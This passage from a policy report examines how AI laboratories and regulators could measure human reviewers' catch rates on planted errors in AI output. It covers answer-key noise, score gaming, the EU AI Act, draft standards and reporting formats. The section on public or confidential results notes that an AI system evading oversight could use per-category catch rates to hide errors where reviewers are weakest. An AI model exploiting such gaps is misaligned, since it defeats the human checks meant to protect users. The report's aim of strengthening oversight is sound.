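An imperfect answer key also makes real changes in reviewers' accuracy look smaller. Suppose each question has a right answer, and two equally good experts who judge independently agree 77% of the time. Each would be right about 87% of the time. If one expert writes the key, a perfect reviewer will score about 87%. A reviewer whose true accuracy falls from 90% to 80% will appear to fall from about 79% to 72%, so the laboratory needs about 2.7 times as many items to detect the change as it would with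 a perfect key.

Knowing why reviewers disagree can help a laboratory decide what to do with a disputed item. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. More time could fix both problems. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new conditions, which an experiment might settle. But 21% came from different views about importance, practicality and novelty. These questions may have no right answer, so a laboratory should not score a reviewer as wrong for holding a different view.

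Leaving out every disputed item, however, would exclude the hardest judgements. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which concerns people who label data for language models, selects hidden test questions whose answers are highly certain. That works well for checking whether annotators are paying attention, but it has the same limitation. A laboratory should therefore report what share of candidate errors it discarded because experts could not agree. If that share rises from 10% to 40% over three years, a steady catch rate covers much less of the work than before.

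### Gaming the scores

Reviewers who want better scores can try to recognise the tests. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that online workers who share information can identify hidden test questions, because the set of questions is small. Reviewers in one office could do something similar by talking to each other. If the laboratory gives each error to 20 reviewers, one after another in random order, it can compare the first ten with the last ten. If the first ten caught 55% and the last ten caught 75%, across many errors, that would suggest earlier reviewers had told later ones about the tests.

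The laboratory can also compare how long reviewers spend on planted and ordinary items of the same type and length. If reviewers spend 12 minutes on planted items and 4 on ordinary ones, they have probably learned to tell the two apart. The comparison should include only items that reviewers approved, because writing up an error takes time.

Managers have easier ways to improve the figures. They can test with obvious errors, run the tests in a quiet week, move weak reviewers to other work beforehand or train the team on the types of error that will appear. They can also publish only good results. Chan and colleagues warn that organisations with strong detection rates in controlled tests might share them selectively.

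Someone outside the review team should therefore choose the errors, control the timing and hold the answer key. Before each wave, the laboratory should write down its scoring rules and the list of eligible reviewers, and it should keep the results of people who leave partway through. Managers whose bonuses depend on the catch rate will also be tempted to press reviewers to reject anything doubtful. This would show up as more false alarms on the corrected twins, but only if the laboratory reports the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

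## What regulators ask for and what could be reported to them

A laboratory that measured its reviewers' catch rate every six months would be doing more than European law clearly requires. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's main rule on human oversight. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as the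 tendency to rely too much on AI output.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rule applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. A laboratory's review of its own AI agents' code would not normally count as a high-risk use, but the article is still a useful model because standards bodies are working out how a company could show that its oversight is effective.

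Awareness of automation bias is weak evidence that a reviewer can resist it. In one of the spacecraft experiments, most of the students who had received only a warning still missed the software's first failure. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it. The provider must make awareness possible, but the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) decides how many outputs a reviewer has to check in a day.

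Deployers have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the German engineering association VDE explains in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). An employer might offer a course certificate as proof of competence, even if the certified person would miss most errors at work.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although governments can exempt areas such as policing and border control. If each person catches 60% of false matches and they make their mistakes independently, together they stop 84%. If each catches 20%, they stop 36%. The deployer has two checkers in both cases, but people the system wrongly identifies are much better protected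 in the first.

### What the draft standards contain

Technical standards could turn these general duties into procedures that a company can follow. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for such standards in May 2023 (Laux 2023, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*). They had planned to cover human oversight in a standard called EN 18229-1, and VDE still described the standard that way in February 2026. But CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* now covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to a separate part, prEN 18229-3.

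The draft of prEN 18229-3 includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias", which takes up less than a page, according to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October.

The heading leaves open whether companies would have to measure a catch rate, and a test for automation bias could leave it out. Such a test might measure only the difference between how often people catch errors with and without misleading advice from an AI. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors alone and 50% after seeing the advice would show a clear bias, while one who catches 40% either way would show none, despite missing more errors.

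The draft could become a standard quickly. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports an October 2025 decision to speed up the committee's work. If a draft passes the vote at the end of its public enquiry, the standards bodies can publish it without the usual final vote. Anyone who wants the standard to require catch rates may have little time to argue for them.

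ISO/IEC is also preparing an international standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which applies to organisations of all types. The public enquiry on the draft in Germany ran until 16 February 2026. Because the document offers guidance, any advice in it on testing overseers would be a recommendation unless a law or contract made it binding.

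### Forced errors and simulated anomalies

Some European authorities have proposed tests that come close to planting errors. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, describes a "forced error" mode in its non-binding guide to Article 14, in which an AI system is set to produce some wrong outputs so that the deployer can check whether people notice. For example, insulin pump software might propose an unsuitable dose, and the doctor should recognise it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one.

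AESIA recommends this mode for training and testing before release, but only in a test environment, because a forced error in live operation could lead to a real one. The restriction makes sense for insulin, since a dose that a doctor wrongly approves could reach a patient. A laboratory can more safely plant bugs in ordinary work if its software prevents their release. Planting them there would measure oversight in daily work, which a separate test cannot do.

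The Spanish proposal could still produce a useful series of results. AESIA says deployers could use the mode at any time in a realistic test environment, so they could show reviewers the same errors every year. They would also need to count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, which the guide does not mention.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends regular external audits of how much people depend on automated decisions. As an example, it cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that such a high figure may reflect justified trust. The figure, like any override rate, cannot show whether the officers overruled the system in the right cases.

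The EDPS also suggests occasionally presenting overseers with simulated anomalies, which would give clearer evidence. Its example is airport security, where fake threats are planted in X-ray images to keep screeners alert. The EDPS notes that such checks also provide data on attention over time. The paper ends by calling for standard measures of how well overseers detect and correct errors, but does not define any.

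### A minimum score, as in aviation

European aviation rules already require extra training for security screeners whose catch rate on planted threats falls below a minimum. A similar rule for people who review AI output would be stronger than a duty to be aware of automation bias, because an inspector could check whether each reviewer had reached the minimum.

Some good reviewers would score below the minimum by chance and be sent for training. If the minimum were 60%, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average would have about an 11% chance of falling below it on a test with 20 planted errors. With 104 planted errors, the number per half-year in the earlier example of a testing programme, the chance would be less than 2%. An unnecessary training session does little harm, so an employer can accept some of these mistakes.

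A minimum catch rate would also need a limit on false alarms. A low score may have causes that training can't fix. The EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats for bad procedures or an unmanageable number of alerts. If half the reviewers fall below the minimum in the same month, the employer should look at the workload and the software before blaming them.

### Checklists or empirical tests

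A regulator could check whether a company's oversight is effective by inspecting its arrangements or testing its overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would work with the AI for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed and corrected wrong outputs.

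Checklists are cheap and resemble the audits that companies already undergo. With a checklist, a company also knows in advance what it has to do. Langer and colleagues note that legal uncertainty is especially hard on small businesses without a compliance department, and could discourage them from using AI. Vague rules can also be too lenient, because a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

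But a company can satisfy a checklist without having effective oversight. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, so an auditor could have ticked the box for the power to override. In practice, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

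An empirical test conducted away from the advisers' ordinary work might also have missed part of the problem, because advisers who recognised a wrong category in the test might still have been afraid to change it at work. Planting wrong categories among ordinary cases would have revealed this, provided that the testers corrected the planted errors before they affected anyone.

Empirical tests provide evidence of whether people catch errors. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests need specialists and a lot of resources, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. In the earlier example, a programme for 60 reviewers needed the equivalent of about three full-time staff. That may be reasonable for a large AI laboratory. A small company with two reviewers could give each 20 planted errors, but a combined catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage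 points.

Small companies could share the cost if the provider ran the same test for all its customers. If 50 customers each had two reviewers, and each reviewer was tested on 20 errors, the provider would have 2,000 results. The margin of error for the average catch rate would be only about 3 points, even if results from the same reviewer were somewhat alike. That margin doesn't include any uncertainty about whether the chosen errors were typical. The average would show whether people can generally oversee the product, but it could hide a customer whose reviewers approve everything.

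Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. That would not have helped in the Polish case, where the checklist could have given a clear but misleading result. A regulator could instead use a checklist to find missing basics, such as a working stop button, and then run empirical tests on a random sample of the organisations that pass.

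How often to test is another open question. Langer and colleagues mention AI updates and staff changes as possible reasons to test again. A laboratory could run an extra wave of tests whenever it introduces a new model or replaces a large share of its reviewers.

### Distrust as a reason to test

Laux makes a broader case for testing overseers, based on an idea of "institutionalised distrust" drawn from democratic theory. Democracies use elections, courts and the separation of powers to guard against officials who fail or abuse their position. Laux argues that AI governance should likewise assume that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. This would give people better reason to trust AI governance.

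Laux proposes that organisations test empirically how overseers behave (his principle of justification) and publish the results, especially when the public sector uses the AI (his principle of transparency). He also wants standards under the AI Act to require disclosure of overseers' performance.

Laux applies the same distrust to auditors, who check decisions after they are made. This is useful because auditors can miss errors too. A regulator could test an auditor by giving it review records with planted errors, such as unopened items counted as reviewed. If the auditor approves those records, its approval of a laboratory's real figures deserves less confidence.

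### What laboratories disclose

AI laboratories have published little that would let outsiders judge their reviewers, as Chan and colleagues also note. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command produced one of the few public catch rates, but that rate can be the first in a series only if someone repeats the test under similar conditions.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on AI research, and suggest starting with four promising topics: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI undermines the research, the distribution of computing power, and the share of spending that goes on capital rather than labour. They also want companies to track defects that escaped human review, but these are not among the four topics. A government that collected only these four measures could learn that a laboratory relies more on AI each year without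 learning whether its staff still catch the AI's mistakes.

### A form that a regulator could read

A useful report would fit on one page and let the reader distinguish changes in the reviewers from changes in the AI's errors. The figures below are invented and include 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on anchor set | 71% (± 4) | 70% (± 4) |
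| Catch rate on current set | 66% (± 3) | 54% (± 3) |
| Catch rate on critical errors in current set | 55% (± 7) | 34% (± 7) |
| False alarm rate on corrected items | 9% (± 2) | 10% (± 2) |
| Share of AI output that people reviewed | 60% | 45% |
| Share of reviewers who joined in this half-year | 10% | 25% |
| Anchor catch rate of reviewers who stayed throughout | 72% (± 4) | 71% (± 4) |
| Candidate errors discarded because experts disagreed | 10% | 14% |

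The reviewers in this example have probably not become much worse. Their catch rate on the anchor set and their false alarm rate barely changed, and the reviewers who stayed did about as well as before. But the catch rate on the current set fell by 12 points, 11 more than on the anchor set. The margin of error for that difference is about 7 points, so the newest AI's errors have probably become harder to catch. The drop was largest for critical errors.

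Users' protection fell by more than the catch rate did, because people also reviewed less of the output. If reviewed and unreviewed outputs contain errors equally often, reviewers stopped about 40% of all errors in the first half-year (60% × 66%) and 24% in the second (45% × 54%). A regulator would have good reason to ask the laboratory to slow its output, hire more reviewers or find another way to check the work.

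The full report should give catch rates for every grade of severity. It can also give false alarm rates by grade if each corrected item keeps the grade of the error it used to contain. An average false alarm rate could hide that reviewers reject many harmless changes to a database, where a mistake would be critical, but few to documentation.

The report should also list anything that could make the two periods hard to compare, such as new review software, a different AI model, less time per item or a new AI tool that flags suspected errors. Chan and colleagues say a rise in both high-stakes uses of AI and defects in its output could be a serious concern. The laboratory could therefore also report the share of high-stakes decisions in which it relies on AI.

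### Who should hold the test items

A laboratory that holds its own anchor set could quietly replace hard errors with easier ones and report an improvement. To let the regulator check for this, it could provide a cryptographic hash of the set, a short code that software computes from the files and that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could later check that the laboratory was still using the original errors, even though the regulator had never seen them. The hash would not show whether the errors were realistic or whether reviewers had learned about them.

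An outside auditor would be more independent but might know too little about the laboratory's work to choose realistic errors. The laboratory may also be reluctant to share its code and unpublished research. Laux warns that auditors may try to please the companies that hire them to win more work. He suggests rotating auditors but acknowledges that this could make it harder for them to build skill. Rotation would also let more people see the anchor set, which would increase the risk of a leak.

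Dividing the work could limit these problems. A public body could hold the anchor set for many years and decide when the laboratory uses each error. A quality team inside the laboratory, separate from the reviewers and their managers, could write the current set, because it knows what the newest AI gets wrong. Rotating auditors could check the scoring without seeing the anchor errors still in use. A few engineers at the laboratory would still need to know which items are planted so they can remove them safely.

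Using the same anchor set at several laboratories would make their results easier to compare, but a reviewer who moved from one to another could already know the errors. The laboratories' code and working methods also differ, so an error that looks ordinary at one could stand out at another. Each laboratory probably needs its own anchor set to track change over time, even if regulators add a few shared errors for comparison.

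### Public or confidential results

Laux favours publishing overseers' results, whereas Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some information only with auditors or key government officials, to protect commercial secrets or people's privacy. Publication lets customers and researchers question a laboratory's conclusions, and makes it harder for the laboratory to report only its good years.

Detailed results could help someone deceive the reviewers. If a laboratory announced that its reviewers catch 80% of security flaws but only 20% of misleading statistical analyses, an attacker would know where to hide an error. An AI system trying to evade oversight could use the same information. The laboratory could publish its overall catch rates, false alarm rates, coverage and margins of error, and give the results for each type of error only to the regulator and auditors.

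Secrecy can stop outsiders from checking whether two rounds of testing are comparable, as it did with the American airport tests. An auditor could reduce this problem by publicly confirming that the laboratory used the same anchor set, scoring rules and type of reviewer in both rounds.

Chan and colleagues also suggest publishing industry-wide totals from confidential reports. These totals could show a general decline, but an average can hide a laboratory whose reviewers miss most errors. Five laboratories with equal numbers of test results would average 60% if reviewers at each caught 60% of errors, or if reviewers at four caught 70% and those at the fifth caught 20%. A regulator would need the separate figures to know which laboratory to inspect.

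### When the measure becomes a target

Once a catch rate affects a laboratory's reputation or its permission to release a model, managers have a reason to raise the figure however they can. The EDPS describes how targets distorted human review in Robodebt, an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but targets rewarded the number of notices issued rather than their accuracy, and many staff processed notices without properly reviewing them.

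A target for the catch rate could also do harm, because reviewers can score higher by checking fewer items more slowly. Suppose they need 5 minutes on average to find an error and spend 5 minutes on each item. In Lijo's model, they catch about 63% of the errors in the items they check. If they cover 60% of the output, they stop about 38% of all errors. If they spend 10 minutes on each item instead, their catch rate rises to 86%, but they cover only 30% of the output and stop 26% of all errors. The laboratory would report a large improvement in its catch rate while more errors reached users.

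Regulators could make the catch rate harder to game by judging it together with coverage and false alarms. They could also start by requiring laboratories to measure and report results, without setting a minimum score. A laboratory would then have less reason to test reviewers on easy errors, although a poor result could still embarrass it. If regulators do set a minimum, they should first find out how much scores vary between laboratories and how often a good laboratory would fail by chance.

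An outside body could provide a further check by occasionally planting its own errors without telling the reviewers or their managers in advance. If the laboratory's reported catch rate rose from 60% to 80% over two years while the rate in comparable outside tests stayed at 55%, the regulator should investigate whether the reviewers had learned to recognise the laboratory's tests.
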